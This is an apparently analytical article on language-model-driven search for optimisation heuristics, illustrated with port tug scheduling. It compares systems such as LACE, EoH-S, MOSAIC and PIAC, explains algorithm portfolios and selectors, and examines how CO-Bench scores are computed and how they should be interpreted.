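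In the highest-scoring run, the first policy scored 62.49. The records showed that vehicles rarely charged until their batteries were empty and often traveled far without a load. Fixing these problems raised the score to 70.28 in one round. The agents then gave priority to products that were close to completion, and the score reached 75.98 by the fifth round. Later records showed that this priority was too strong, because the early workstations were running out of material. The agents balanced the two better, and the score reached 78.61 in the eighth round.

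The controlled comparison gives only modest support to the idea that the database helps the agents improve the policies. Without the database, the average final score over five runs fell from 77.51 to 76.16 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 72.84 to 69.28 with the weaker GPT-5.4-mini. For both models, the ranges of scores with and without the database overlapped. Removing the database also prevented the policies from estimating their own settings from past data, so the agents' loss of the records may not explain the whole drop. The agents without the database still saw separate results for production, quality and vehicle use, rather than just a single score.

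Proposing only one change per round hurt performance more, lowering the averages to 73.65 and 66.22. This version also tried fewer programs in total, which may explain most of the drop.

The checker in a tug system already goes through each tug's jobs in order, so it would need little extra work to record empty trips, idle periods and the ships that waited longest.

### Whether the search is necessary

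Baek's main result challenges all of these systems. Each model received one prompt with an exact mathematical description of a problem and no hints about how to solve it. The problems came from ten classes in inventory control, queueing and product assortment. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a reusable algorithm, its average result in every class was better than that of the best earlier method or within 0.1 percent of it.

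A single query could involve a lot of work, though, because in the inventory and queueing tests the model could run up to an hour of Python over 50 calls before answering. This let it write, test and revise programs by itself. Baek therefore repeated some queries without letting the model run code. The inventory and assortment programs were almost as good as before. The results were mixed in queueing, where a few servers have to choose which line of jobs to work on. On a small network with two servers, the cost rose from 0.003 percent above the optimum to 9.74 percent above it. On larger networks, the cost went from 5 percent below that of a specially trained AI policy to 2.39 percent above it.

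The queueing problems are the closest of the three to tug scheduling, since a tug also has to choose which waiting job to take. Results on these problems suggest that testing helps even a very strong model, though the model may be able to do much of the testing within a single query.

The wording of the request mattered even more. When Baek asked for one algorithm for all queueing networks of up to seven servers, the result performed 98.2 percent worse than the optimum on the two-server network. A port should therefore describe its own kind of tug-scheduling problem to the model rather than ask for a general scheduler.

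Language models do much worse with single requests on the FrontierOR benchmark, which has 180 problems from operations research papers and large instances much closer to industrial scale. Wang, Hajek and colleagues (2026) report in *The FrontierOR Challenge* that the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, matched the commercial solver Gurobi on only 39 percent of the large instances. The model wrote one program per problem and had a few chances to fix runtime errors.

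Claude Fable 5 did far better in Baek's study than on FrontierOR. Its reusable algorithms came within 0.5 percent of the best tuned method on 23 of 26 instances of one inventory problem. Since the model is the same, the difference must come mostly from the tasks and the standards. FrontierOR describes its problems in prose, so the model also has to work out the mathematics. A solution counts as a match only if it is within 1 percent of Gurobi's and takes no longer to compute.

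Weaker models benefit more from help. *OR for AI That Does OR* (2026) tested Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.5 on five FrontierOR problems. A single attempt reached the reference optimum in 48 percent of runs with Qwen3.6 and 29 percent with Qwen3.5. A structured workflow that includes building a simulator reached 95 to 100 percent on four of the five problems, even at its smallest setting. Baek's weakest model, GPT-5.1, also did poorly with single queries, producing a reusable inventory algorithm that cost 30 to 79 percent more than the optimum on six small instances.

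| Study | Strongest model | Problems | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek | GPT-5.6 Sol | Inventory, queueing and assortment, stated exactly | One query, with up to an hour of Python for inventory and queueing | Within 0.1% of the best earlier methods, or better, on average in every class |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 180 problems, stated in prose | One program and a few repairs | Matched Gurobi on 39% of large instances |
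| Li and Li | Gemini 3.1 Pro | One simulated factory | About nine rounds, with several programs in each | Average final score of 77.51, from a start of 62.49 |
| Zhu and colleagues (SimpleEvol) | GPT-5-mini | Two routing problems and flow-shop scheduling | Up to 820 programs | Tours 4.77% above near-optimal with 50 cities |
| Farahbakhsh and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Five programming contests | $120 to $200 per contest | First place in all five |

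Several of these studies don't test whether search beats a single query. Li and Li started from a simple rule-based policy, for example, so their gain of 15 points includes whatever one good query would have achieved. LACE was compared more directly with a simple request to an AI, scoring 0.945 on the 36 test problems against 0.571 for the request. But Techno-Science doesn't name the model behind the request or say whether the model could test its own code.

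It is sensible to start by querying the strongest available model a few times independently and using the best program as the baseline. This small search guards against getting a defective program. When Baek repeated each query ten times, three of the 100 programs were defective, all among the 30 for product assortment. At the product assortment rate of one in ten, two independent tries would both fail about 1 percent of the time. A longer search is worthwhile if it clearly beats this baseline on new instances. That seems most likely when the port has unusual rules, the instances are very large, or the port can only use a weaker model.

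### How the loop fails

Crashes are the easiest failures to notice, but they can spread. *Experience-Guided Reflective Co-Evolution of Prompts and Heuristics* (2025) warns that later programs often inherit errors from earlier ones, which wastes much of the budget. When this happens, the same error message keeps appearing. Li and Li's system sends a failed program back to the model for repair a limited number of times, then discards it if it still fails.

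Timeouts may appear only on larger instances. Suppose a program tries every order of ships for one tug and checks a billion orders per second. With 12 ships it needs about half a second, but with 14 it needs 87 seconds. If the limit is 60 seconds and no development instance has more than 12 ships, the program finishes every development instance in time but times out on a day with 14 ships. The FrontierOR Challenge sets limits of 10 seconds, 60 seconds or 5 minutes, depending on the problem, and a program that exceeds its limit scores zero on that instance. A program can avoid this by tracking its running time and returning its best schedule so far before the limit.

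A search can also stall, when the best score stops improving and new programs are just old ones with different variable names or slightly different numbers. One of Li and Li's runs with a single proposal per round ended at 62.36, practically where it started. Possible remedies include keeping separate islands of programs, as FunSearch does, and rejecting programs that are too similar to earlier ones. AgentDiscover starts a new agent, which raised the chance of an improvement after more than five submissions without progress.

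Comparing code is a poor way to find duplicates, because programs that look different can always return the same schedules. Comparing schedules is better, but the result depends on which instances are used. The rules a + p and 2a + p from the illustration look like duplicates in both development ports, but they can differ in a third. Suppose ship A is 20 minutes from the tug and needs 10 minutes of service, ship B is 5 minutes away and needs 30, and the ships are 20 minutes apart. The a + p rule starts with A, for a total wait of 70 minutes, while the 2a + p rule starts with B, for a total of 60.

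The a + p rule has overfitted, meaning it suits the development instances better than new ones. The usual sign is a good development score and a much worse score on instances the search has never used. CO-Bench, the likely source of LACE's 36 problems, gives agents a development set and hides its evaluation function, as Ha and colleagues describe.

Baek ran the finished inventory programs on new instances without letting the models change them. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs still beat the best tuned method every time, but Claude Fable 5's program beat it on only 13 of 30 new instances with fixed delivery times. Baek also found that all 628 instances in one assortment benchmark shared a simple structure that made them much easier to solve than they looked. The models' programs also did well on new instances without that structure, but a simple heuristic could solve those too.

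Luck causes a similar problem when the evaluation includes random events. A search that tests hundreds of policies and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to pick a policy that was tested on easy events. Li and Li's system never retests the current best policy during the search, so a lucky score can also block better policies that come later. After the search, Li and Li tested the final policy on 100 new sets of events, and it beat the competing methods on all of them.

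## Keeping programs that complement one another and choosing between them

The searches described so far mostly return the single program with the best average score. LACE keeps several programs. Those with the best individual scores may make a poor set, so LACE needs a way to judge the set as a whole.

Suppose a port has three programs and has tried them on four past days. The table gives the average wait per ship in minutes, using invented numbers:

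| Program | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| B | 21 | 21 | 31 | 31 | 26 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 18 | 18 | 29 |

A and B have the best averages, but B is one minute worse than A every day, so a port with both would always use A and its average would stay at 25 minutes. C has the worst average but is by far the best program on days 3 and 4. With A and C, the port can use A on the first two days and C on the other two, which brings the average down to 19 minutes.

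Liu and colleagues designed EoH-S to look for sets like A and C. They define the value of a set of programs H as

F(H) = (1/m) Σ_i min f_i(h), with the minimum taken over the programs h in H,

where m is the number of instances and f_i(h) is the cost of program h on instance i. For each instance, the formula takes the lowest cost that any program in the set achieves, and then it averages these costs. Lower is better. Here F({A, B}) = 25 and F({A, C}) = 19.

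### Building a set one program at a time

Adding a program to a set never makes F worse, because the lowest cost on each instance either falls or stays the same. As the set grows, the improvement from adding a given program shrinks or stays the same, because the program helps on an instance only by the amount it beats the set's best result there, and a larger set's best result is at least as good.

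For example, adding A to a set that contains only C lowers F from 29 to 19 minutes. If the set already contains B and C, adding A lowers F only from 19.5 to 19 minutes. Liu and colleagues prove both properties, which mathematicians call monotonicity and supermodularity.

These properties justify a simple way to choose a set. Greedy selection starts with the program that has the best average, then repeatedly adds whichever program lowers F the most. In the table, it picks A and then C. Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard in general, but greedy selection of k programs always achieves at least a fraction

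1 − k/(e(k − 1))

of the largest possible improvement over the best single program, where e is about 2.718. That is 59 percent for ten programs but only 26 percent for two.

Greedy selection can miss the best set. Suppose we add a program D that scores 22 minutes every day. D has the best average, so greedy selection picks it first and then adds C, which brings the average to 20. The best pair is still A and C, with an average of 19, so greedy selection saves two of the three minutes that a second program could save. If it can pick a third program, it adds A and also reaches 19.

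The guarantee covers only programs that already exist. If none of them does well on days 3 and 4, no selection method can fix that, so a system also has to get the language model to write programs like C.

### Portfolios before language models

Algorithm portfolios are much older than AI that writes programs. In *Evolving Parallel Algorithm Portfolios via Potential-Aware Instance Generation with LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite work by Huberman, Lukose and Hogg from 1997 and by Gomes and Selman from 2001. In 2010, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown introduced Hydra, an early system that builds a complementary set of algorithms automatically. Other systems divide the problem instances into groups and build one algorithm for each group.

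Hydra and similar systems mostly tune the settings of existing solvers, so they can't produce an algorithm with a new structure, whereas a language model can because it writes code. The newer systems keep the older idea of judging programs as a set but apply it to a much larger range of possible programs.

### How EoH-S finds specialists

EoH-S stores each program with a list of its costs on every training instance, not just its average. It keeps ten programs at a time. Each round has three steps:

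1. Ask the language model for ten new programs, choosing between two kinds of request at random. One kind shows the model the two programs whose cost lists differ most and asks for something unlike the existing designs. The other asks it to refine a single program, usually one with a good average.
2. Run the new programs on all the training instances.
3. Put the ten old and ten new programs together and choose ten of them by greedy selection.

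Step 3 matters most. On the 128 bin-packing instances used for training, the full system needed 3.26 percent more bins than the theoretical minimum. When Liu and colleagues instead kept the programs with the best averages, the figure rose to 3.73 percent, no better than the 3.71 percent from the ten best programs of ReEvo, which looks for a single good heuristic. Removing either kind of request in step 1 raised the figure only to about 3.35 percent. Keeping five programs instead of ten gave 3.33 percent, so most of the benefit seems to come from the first few.

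The traveling salesman results are a better test because the programs were tested on new instances. The training instances had 10 to 200 cities in clusters, while the test instances had 50 to 500 cities spread evenly. The programs built each tour one city at a time. The table shows the percentage by which their tours were longer than near-optimal ones. To make the comparison fair, the other methods also used their ten best programs.

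| Cities | EoH-S | Best competing set of ten | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 49% |
| 100 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 200 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 27% |
| 500 | 11.1 | 15.7 | 29% |

Liu and colleagues describe the reduction as 50 to 60 percent at all sizes, but their own figures show 27 to 49 percent, which is still a large improvement. On TSPLib, a standard collection of traveling salesman instances, EoH-S's tours were 9.3 percent longer than the reference tours, compared with 16.5 percent for the best competing set.

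A complementary set of programs can still produce poor solutions. On standard vehicle routing instances, where several vehicles with limited capacity share the deliveries, the EoH-S solutions were 17 to 43 percent worse than the reference, depending on the collection of instances. These programs never revise a choice, and combining ten of them doesn't remove that weakness.

### Creating instances that separate the programs

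EoH-S can reward a specialist only if the training instances include cases where the program excels. If the ships were close together on every training day, a program for days when they are spread out would earn no credit. The system in *MOSAIC* therefore creates new instances as it searches.

It sorts instances into a grid by measurable features, such as statistics of the distances between cities. For tugs, one axis of the grid could be the number of ships per tug, and another the average travel time between ships. Each filled cell holds up to three instances, the program that does best on them, and the language model's notes on what works there. A round goes as follows:

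1. Choose ten pairs of programs, favoring programs whose cells are far apart.
2. For each pair, have the language model write code that creates and alters instances. Run this code for up to ten generations, each time keeping the 50 instances on which one program costs the most relative to the other. Then do the same with the roles reversed.
3. If one of the two programs never wins, give its cells to the other. If both can win, fit a small decision tree that predicts the winner from the features of the instance, and add instances to the grid if the prediction is right.
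4. Have the language model explain where each program is strong. Using these notes, it writes hybrids of the pairs and adapts existing programs to neglected parts of the grid.
5. Test each new program in only one part of the grid, and let it take over any cells there in which it does best.

Step 5 protects specialized programs. The system compares a program adapted to spread-out days with others on similar days, so it doesn't discard that program for doing badly in a compact harbor. When the search ends, the system greedily selects the final portfolio using separate validation instances.

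The tug rules a + p and 2a + p from the previous section illustrate what step 2 can do. They gave the same schedules in the two development ports but different ones in a third. A search for instances that favor 2a + p could find that third port. A search for instances that favor a + p would find none, because 2a + p is always optimal with one tug and two ships that are both ready. The a + p rule would therefore lose its cells.

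*MOSAIC* reports tests on the traveling salesman problem, vehicle routing, and the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each method wrote 300 programs per run, and the results come from nine runs. For each instance, the researchers took the best result from each method's top three or top five programs.

With five programs written by GPT-5-nano, the MOSAIC tours for 50 cities were 5.03 percent longer than the reference, compared with 5.51 percent for EoH-S. The difference was larger for 200 cities, where MOSAIC's tours were 10.96 percent longer than the reference and EoH-S's were 14.05 percent longer, although the search had trained only on 50 cities. With GPT-4o-mini, the results for 200 cities were closer, at 14.06 percent for MOSAIC and 15.28 percent for EoH-S.

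MOSAIC also did better than the other language-model methods on knapsack problems, though the study has no results for EoH-S on these. But on the largest problems, with 500 items, its top three programs from GPT-5-nano fell 0.177 percent short of the optimum, while a simple hand-written greedy rule fell only 0.135 percent short. With five programs, MOSAIC beat the rule, falling 0.118 percent short.

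Protecting specialist programs seems to matter more than generating hard instances for them. Across a set of traveling salesman tests, removing the new instances raised the average excess length only slightly, from 9.57 percent to 10.24 percent. Replacing the grid with an ordinary population of 20 programs raised it to 13.12 percent, but this change also removed the local tests and the stored notes, so the increase can't be attributed to the grid alone.

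Comparing EoH-S with the ten programs that have the best averages from an ordinary search could be unfair, because those may not be the search's ten most complementary programs. *MOSAIC* helps to check this by reporting what each method could achieve with the best program from its entire pool on every instance. With GPT-4o-mini and 50 cities, the tours were 7.30 percent too long for EoH-S and 8.41 percent for the best method that searches for a single program, which supports EoH-S. With GPT-5-nano and 100 cities, however, EoH-S did worse, at 8.65 percent compared with 7.82. MOSAIC had the best pool in both cases, at 6.10 and 5.74 percent.

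### Starting with eight instances

A port may have only a few well-recorded days to train on. PIAC, a system by Zhang and colleagues, started with eight instances and kept five programs. It alternates between improving the programs and adding instances. A language model writes both the programs and the code that alters existing instances to make new ones.

PIAC then has to choose which new instances to keep. If it keeps the hardest ones, some may be hard for every program, and the system may learn little from them. Measuring hardness also requires a near-optimal solution for comparison, which the port may not have.

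Instead, PIAC tests whether small random changes to the programs would help. In a simple tour-building program, for example, the code written by the language model gives each unvisited city a priority, and the tour goes to the city with the highest one. PIAC multiplies the priorities by random factors, typically within a percent or two of 1, and runs 64 noisy versions of the programs. If the best noisy version does much better than the original portfolio, the portfolio was making avoidable mistakes on that instance. PIAC scores the instance by

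(cost of the portfolio − lowest cost with noise) / (lower of the two costs).

If the portfolio has a total wait of 320 minutes and the best noisy version has a total wait of 290, the score is 30/290, or about 10 percent. After every 100 programs, PIAC adds the eight instances with the highest scores to the training set.

A new program can enter the portfolio only by replacing a member, and only if F improves. Suppose the portfolio contains A and B from the first table, and the language model writes C. Replacing A would give an average of 19.5, and replacing B would give 19, so C replaces B.

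PIAC also changes how the system pairs programs when it prompts for a new one. It favors pairs that would do much better together than the better of the two does alone. This gain is 6 minutes for A and C. EoH-S instead looks for the largest total difference between two programs' daily results, which is 64 minutes for A and C. A large difference doesn't make two programs complementary, since a useless program with a result of 100 minutes every day differs from A by 300 but gives no gain when paired with it. Greedy selection should normally remove such a program.

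Zhang and colleagues tested the pairing rules with 100 programs per run and no new instances. When cities were placed at random, the tours were 15.89 percent too long with PIAC's rule, 16.47 percent with the EoH-S rule and 17.52 percent with random pairs.

In the main test, all the systems trained on random layouts of 200 cities and wrote 400 programs. The researchers tested them on six kinds of layout, including clusters and grids. PIAC's tours were 11.90 percent too long on average, compared with 14.83 percent for EoH-S and 18.44 percent for EoH, the best of the single-program methods. In vehicle routing, the averages were 18.29 percent for PIAC and 20.60 percent for EoH-S.

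The traveling salesman figure rose from 11.90 to 13.47 percent when the researchers created the new instances with a fixed random operator instead of code from the language model, and to 13.12 percent when they chose the hardest instances instead of those with the highest noise scores. PIAC's way of creating and choosing instances therefore helps, at least with simple tour-building programs.

It made almost no difference with guided local search, a stronger procedure that keeps revising a complete tour. PIAC's tours were 0.050 percent too long on average, and EoH-S's were 0.056 percent too long. PIAC did slightly better with the hardest instances, at 0.044 percent. The best single-program method was already at 0.170 percent. A portfolio still helped, but running five programs takes five times as much computing as running one, and a local search can also improve with more time.

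The language model made a larger difference than many of these design choices. On the random layouts, PIAC's tours were 11.54 percent too long with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10.08 percent with DeepSeek-V4, but 17.72 percent with Kimi-K2.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that results improve consistently with the model's capability. That is hard to reconcile with the result for GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model whose tours were 13.63 percent too long, clearly better than Kimi's.

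### Running every program

All these results assume that the user gets the best program in the set for each instance. The simplest way to ensure this is to run every program, check the schedules, and keep the feasible one with the best objective value. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the usual way to use a parallel portfolio. It needs no training, and if one program crashes or returns an infeasible schedule, the portfolio can still use a schedule from another.

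When programs finish in a second, there is little reason not to run them all. Ten take ten seconds on one processor, or about one second on ten. The decision is harder for programs that improve their schedules for as long as they run. Suppose the costs in the first table come from five-minute runs, and the port has one processor and ten minutes. It can run A and C for five minutes each and get an average cost of 19. Or it can run A for all ten minutes, which is better only if the extra time lowers A's average from 25 to less than 19.

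Running every program also requires the port to know the whole instance in advance. In online bin packing, the program must place each item as soon as it arrives, so nobody can pack the same items in ten ways and then keep the best result. The EoH-S figures for bin packing take the best of ten programs after the last item has arrived, so they assume a perfect choice of program, and a real packing line would do worse.

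Tug scheduling falls somewhere in between, because a port knows about some jobs in the morning and receives other requests later. It can run every program on the known jobs and compare the planned schedules, but the program with the best morning plan may not handle the later requests best. The port could test the programs on simulated requests, but this takes more time, and the test's usefulness depends on how realistic the simulation is.

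### Predicting the best program

The alternative is to predict from the instance which program will do best. *Synthesizing Feature Extractors* (Xia, Ansótegui and Szeider, 2026) traces this to Rice's 1976 algorithm selection problem. A feature extractor turns each instance i into a list of numbers φ(i), and a selector S uses the list to choose a program, S(φ(i)). The goal is the best total performance within a limited budget. For tugs, the features might include the number of ships per tug, the ratio of travel time to service time, and how tightly the ships cluster.

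The selector learns from the results of running every program on past instances. Researchers then compare it with two reference points. The single best solver is the program with the best overall performance, used on every instance. The virtual best solver is an imaginary selector that always picks the best program for each instance. In the first table, the single best solver averages 25 and the virtual best solver averages 19.

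A real selector can do worse than both. If it sends day 1 to C and gets the other days right, the average rises from 19 to 24, and nearly all the benefit is gone. If it also sends day 3 to A, the average is 27, which is worse than using A every day. The number of correct choices reveals surprisingly little about the result:

| Programs used on days 1 to 4 | Correct choices | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
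| A, A, C, C | 4 | 19 |
| B, B, C, C | 2 | 19.5 |
| C, A, C, C | 3 | 24 |
| A, A, A, A | 2 | 25 |
| C, A, A, C | 2 | 27 |
| C, C, C, C | 2 | 29 |

A selector that uses B instead of A picks the wrong program half the time but loses only half a minute. It does much better than the selector that is right on three days but sends day 1 to C. Builders should therefore train and judge a selector by how much time its choices lose.

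If the selector chooses only between A and C, a mistake adds 20 minutes on day 1 or 2 and 12 minutes on day 3 or 4, for an average of 16. If the selector is wrong with probability q each day, the expected average is 19 + 16q minutes. To keep this below 25, q must be less than 0.375, which means the selector must be right more than 62.5 percent of the time. Choosing by coin toss would give an expected average of 27 minutes.

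### Language models that write the features

Designing good features usually requires an expert who knows the problem. Xia and colleagues gave this job to an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini. The agent reads a problem written in MiniZinc, a language for describing constraints, and writes a Python program that turns any instance of that problem into 50 numbers. It runs the program and fixes errors until the program works. On average, this took about three and a half minutes and cost about 27 cents.

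For vehicle routing, the features included average demand and how central the depot is. People can read and correct such features much more easily than those a neural network learns.

The researchers tested the features on vehicle routing, car sequencing (ordering cars on an assembly line), and a problem about error-correcting codes. The portfolio had five existing solvers, including Gurobi and CPLEX, with 20 minutes per instance. The table shows how often the selectors picked the best solver on new instances, using the selection tool that did best for each set of features.

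| Method | Vehicle routing | Car sequencing | Error-correcting codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best solver | 79.5% | 49.0% | 78.2% |
| Expert-designed features | 84.4% | 62.1% | 79.2% |
| Features from the language model | 85.8% | 64.0% | 84.7% |

The improvement over the expert's features is clear for error-correcting codes and small for the other two problems. The researchers report an advantage of up to 8.3 percentage points when both kinds of features are used with the same tool. When each is used with its best tool, the largest difference is 5.5 points.

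The language model's results in the table also come from the best of three runs of the agent. With the tool that did best on car sequencing, nine successful runs averaged 60.5 percent, below the expert's 62.1 percent, and the worst run reached 52.8 percent. Since a run costs so little, a port could generate several extractors and choose one using separate validation instances. A current language model would probably also be more reliable than o4-mini, which is from 2025.

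A more serious problem with car sequencing is that none of the selectors tested did better than using the single best solver every time. The study compares them by the average rank of the chosen solver, where 1 is the best of the five. The single best solver had an average rank of 1.616, while the selector that was right 64 percent of the time had a worse average of 1.735. That selector chose the best solver more often, but its mistakes were worse. If each correct choice counts as rank 1, its mistakes had an average rank of about 3.0, compared with 2.2 for the instances on which the single best solver wasn't the best. Even the selectors that the researchers trained to improve the rank didn't beat the single best solver, and the only selectors that matched it used that solver every time.

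Ranks don't show how much worse a schedule is, so we can't tell whether the selector would have saved money. When solvers are almost equally good, a rank of 3 may mean a schedule only slightly worse than the best, but with programs like A and C, a wrong choice can double the wait.

### How much time prediction saves

Running all five solvers in this study one after another would take up to 100 minutes per instance. Extracting the features and choosing a solver took less than a minute, so choosing and running one solver took at most 21 minutes. Five machines could run all the solvers in parallel within 20 minutes, without any risk of a wrong choice. Predicting which solver to use therefore makes the most sense when computing is scarce and each program takes a long time to run.

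Training a selector also takes a lot of computing time at the start. Suppose a port has ten programs that each take ten minutes to run, and it wants to train a selector on a year of past days. Running every program on every day takes 36,500 minutes, or about 25 days on one processor. *Agentic Optimization* (2026), which studies the choice of algorithms for engineering design, makes the general point that trained selectors are practical only when evaluations require few resources. If the port later adds a program, it has to run that program on the old days too and retrain the selector.

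A port can also combine the two approaches by having the selector pick the two most promising programs, running both, and keeping the better schedule. If one of the two is always the single best solver, and it gets as much time as it would alone, the result can never be worse than using that solver alone. In the table, running A every day alongside the selector's choice would have lowered the average from 27 to 22, because the checker would have rejected C's bad schedule on day 1.

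Techno-Science doesn't say which of these methods LACE uses.

### When a portfolio isn't worth having

If one program is the best on almost every instance, the port should use just that program. The test is how far F falls when a second program is added to the best one. With A and B, F doesn't fall at all, even though their averages are close and both are better than C's.

C is valuable only if the port has days like 3 and 4. If they make up one day in ten, the average with A alone is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21 minutes, and a perfect choice between A and C lowers it to 19.8. A selector that wrongly chooses C on more than about 7 percent of ordinary days would cancel out this gain, since each such mistake adds 20 minutes. Training on artificially hard instances makes it easy to overestimate C's value, because such instances may be much more common in the training set than at the port.

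F can also exaggerate how much the programs complement one another. Suppose a port runs two copies of one program that makes random choices. By chance, each copy will do better on different days, so F will be lower for the pair than for either copy. Running both produces better schedules, but using a selector to pick one wouldn't, because it can't predict which copy will do better. More random restarts of one program could be just as useful as a second program.

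Each additional program also adds maintenance, because when the port changes a rule, someone has to update and test every program that depends on it. EoH-S did nearly as well with five programs as with ten, which suggests that a port can start with a small portfolio. It can then compare the portfolio with the best single program on recent days not used in training. For a fair comparison, both need the same total computing time, and the portfolio's result must include the selector's mistakes. The port should also check the worst results, since a low average can include a few terrible days.

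## How LACE scored and how to read the numbers

LACE averaged 0.945 on 36 established problems, according to Techno-Science. The best competing AI system scored 0.870, and a simple request to an AI scored 0.571. On four new problems based on port logistics, including tug scheduling, LACE scored between 0.97 and 0.99, while five other AI methods failed to produce a program that met all the constraints.

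These are strong results, but judging them requires details that the article leaves out. An existing benchmark probably supplies some of them.

### Where the 36 problems probably come from

CO-Bench has 36 problems, and one of its published results matches a LACE baseline. Sun and colleagues asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to write one program for each problem, and the programs scored 0.5709 on average. This rounds to 0.571, the figure Techno-Science gives for a simple request.

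A coincidence is unlikely, because even a second run of o3-mini would probably have a different average. One more failed problem can lower the average by as much as 1/36, or 0.028. The LACE researchers therefore most likely used CO-Bench and copied the 0.571 from its published results, though this is an inference.

If the inference is right, the 0.571 is weak evidence of what a single request can achieve now. The model in that test couldn't run its program or see a score before submitting it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher in the same test, at about 0.65. A much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did very well with single queries in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*. So the gap of 0.374 between LACE and the single request may partly reflect more than a year of progress in language models.

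The 0.870 is harder to trace because the best AI system on the CO-Bench leaderboard scored 0.842. LACE's strongest competitor was therefore either a newer system or an older one that the researchers reran, perhaps with a better model.

### How CO-Bench scores a program

Most of the problems come from OR-Library, a public archive of operations research data built up over more than 30 years. The test set has 6,482 instances, with up to 11,000 variables each. Nine of the problems are about packing and seven are about scheduling. The rest include routing, cutting and choosing warehouse locations.

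None of the problems involves tugboats. The closest is probably crew scheduling, in which a program assigns tasks to crews. A crew can't do two tasks at once, it must be able to get from each task to the next, and it can't exceed its maximum working time. A port manager would learn more from LACE's score on this problem than from its average score.

For each problem, an AI agent receives a written description, the outline of a function to complete, and some development instances. It can submit programs and see how they score on the development instances, but it can't see the evaluation code or the test instances. In the original experiments, each agent wrote 64 programs. The program with the best development score then had 10 seconds on one processor for each test instance. Sun and colleagues chose a limit too short to find the optimal solution on most of the instances.

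The score for an instance is

min(|h|, |h\*|) / max(|h|, |h\*|),

where h is the objective value of the program's solution and h\* is the optimal or best known value. If the program crashes, runs out of time or returns an infeasible solution, it scores 0. CO-Bench averages these scores within each problem and then across the 36 problems, so a problem with five instances counts as much as one with 500.

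In the spread-out port with one tug and two ships, the total wait is 80 minutes with the better order and 110 with the worse one, so the worse order scores 80/110, or 0.727. The infeasible schedule with a total wait of 50 minutes scores 0.

A score of 0.945 on a minimization problem means the solution's objective value is 5.8 percent higher than the reference value, and a score of 0.870 means it is 14.9 percent higher. But an average of 0.945 can combine many perfect scores with a few zeros, so it doesn't mean that LACE's solutions are typically 5.8 percent above the reference.

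The choice of objective also affects the score. Here is how the worse order in the spread-out port would score with five different objectives:

| Objective | Best order | Worse order | Score of the worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent sailing | 35 | 60 | 0.583 |
| Total waiting | 80 | 110 | 0.727 |
| Completion of the last job | 95 | 120 | 0.792 |
| Total waiting plus service | 140 | 170 | 0.824 |
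| Longest wait | 75 | 80 | 0.938 |

The fourth objective adds to the total wait 60 minutes of service that no schedule can avoid. The difference between the two orders is still 30 minutes, but the score rises from 0.727 to 0.824. Adding any large unavoidable amount to an objective raises scores in this way, so LACE's scores of 0.97 to 0.99 in the port trials don't show that it handled those problems better than the 36 established problems.

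Oddly, the formula also gives a score below 1 to a solution that beats the best known one. A total wait of 76 minutes, against a reference of 80, would score 0.95. The benchmark's code seems to avoid this. Ha and colleagues, who used the benchmark to test their SpecEvo system, describe an uncapped ratio, which would give the same solution 1.05. With that version, a few scores above 1 can hide failures elsewhere in the average.

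### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The early results show how much the score depends on the language model. This table gives average scores and two other measures from Sun and colleagues. "Fully valid" means a program returned a feasible solution in time on every test instance of a problem. The last column gives the share of instances on which the solution was within about 1 percent of the reference, averaged over the problems.

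| Method | Model | Average score | Fully valid problems, out of 36 | Near the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | GPT-4o | 0.400 | 6 | 14% |
| One request | o3-mini | 0.571 | 13 | 19% |
| Best of 64 separate requests | GPT-4o | 0.576 | 10 | 22% |
| Best of 64 separate requests | o3-mini | 0.774 | 17 | 28% |
| FunSearch | GPT-4o | 0.626 | 11 | 18% |
| FunSearch | o3-mini | 0.842 | 18 | 43% |
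| Greedy refinement | o3-mini | 0.840 | 20 | 45% |

Asking o3-mini 64 times and keeping the program with the best development score raised the average from 0.571 to 0.774, three quarters of the improvement FunSearch achieved. LACE also tries many programs, so much of its advantage over a single request could come from repetition alone.

Changing the model matters just as much. FunSearch scored 0.216 higher with o3-mini than with GPT-4o, almost three times LACE's 0.075 margin over its best competitor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a single request did slightly better than GPT-4o with FunSearch. If LACE used a newer model than its competitors, the model alone could explain its margin.

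Greedy refinement, which repeatedly prompts the model to improve the best program so far, came 0.002 behind FunSearch on average but ahead of it on both other measures. The difference in the average is too small to rank the two systems.

The classical baseline scored 0.797. Sun and colleagues built it by choosing and tuning existing solvers, spending about 30 minutes on each problem. It failed on at least one instance in 14 of the 36 problems, so it's a fairly modest standard. LACE scored well above it, at 0.945, but the comparison is only fair if LACE kept to the baseline's limit of 10 seconds on one processor.

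SpecEvo, a more recent system from October 2026, uses a cheap model for most of the programs and occasionally calls an expensive one to change direction. With GPT-5 as the expensive model and Qwen3-30B as the cheap one, its CO-Bench score was 3.8 percent higher than that of its strongest competitor, and it ranked first on more than half of the problems. LACE's score was 8.6 percent higher than that of its own strongest competitor, but we can't tell from these margins which system is better, because the competitors may have been different.

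Ha and colleagues also made the test smaller to fit a three-hour budget. They took at most 50 instances per problem and used 30 percent of them, or at most 15, for testing. With 15 test instances, a single timeout lowers a problem's score by up to 0.067. The full benchmark averages 180 test instances per problem, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Techno-Science doesn't report how many instances the LACE researchers used.

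### What a gap of 0.075 can mean

An average of 0.945 over 36 problems is a total of 34.02 points, and an average of 0.870 is a total of 31.32. The difference is 2.7 points. Here are three ways it could arise, with invented scores for the individual problems:

| Explanation | Best competitor | LACE |
|---|---|---|
| LACE fixes three complete failures | 33 problems at 0.949 and 3 at 0 | 33 at 0.949 and 3 at 0.90 |
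| LACE has fewer partial failures | 27 problems at 0.95 and 9 at 0.63 | 27 at 0.95 and 9 at 0.93 |
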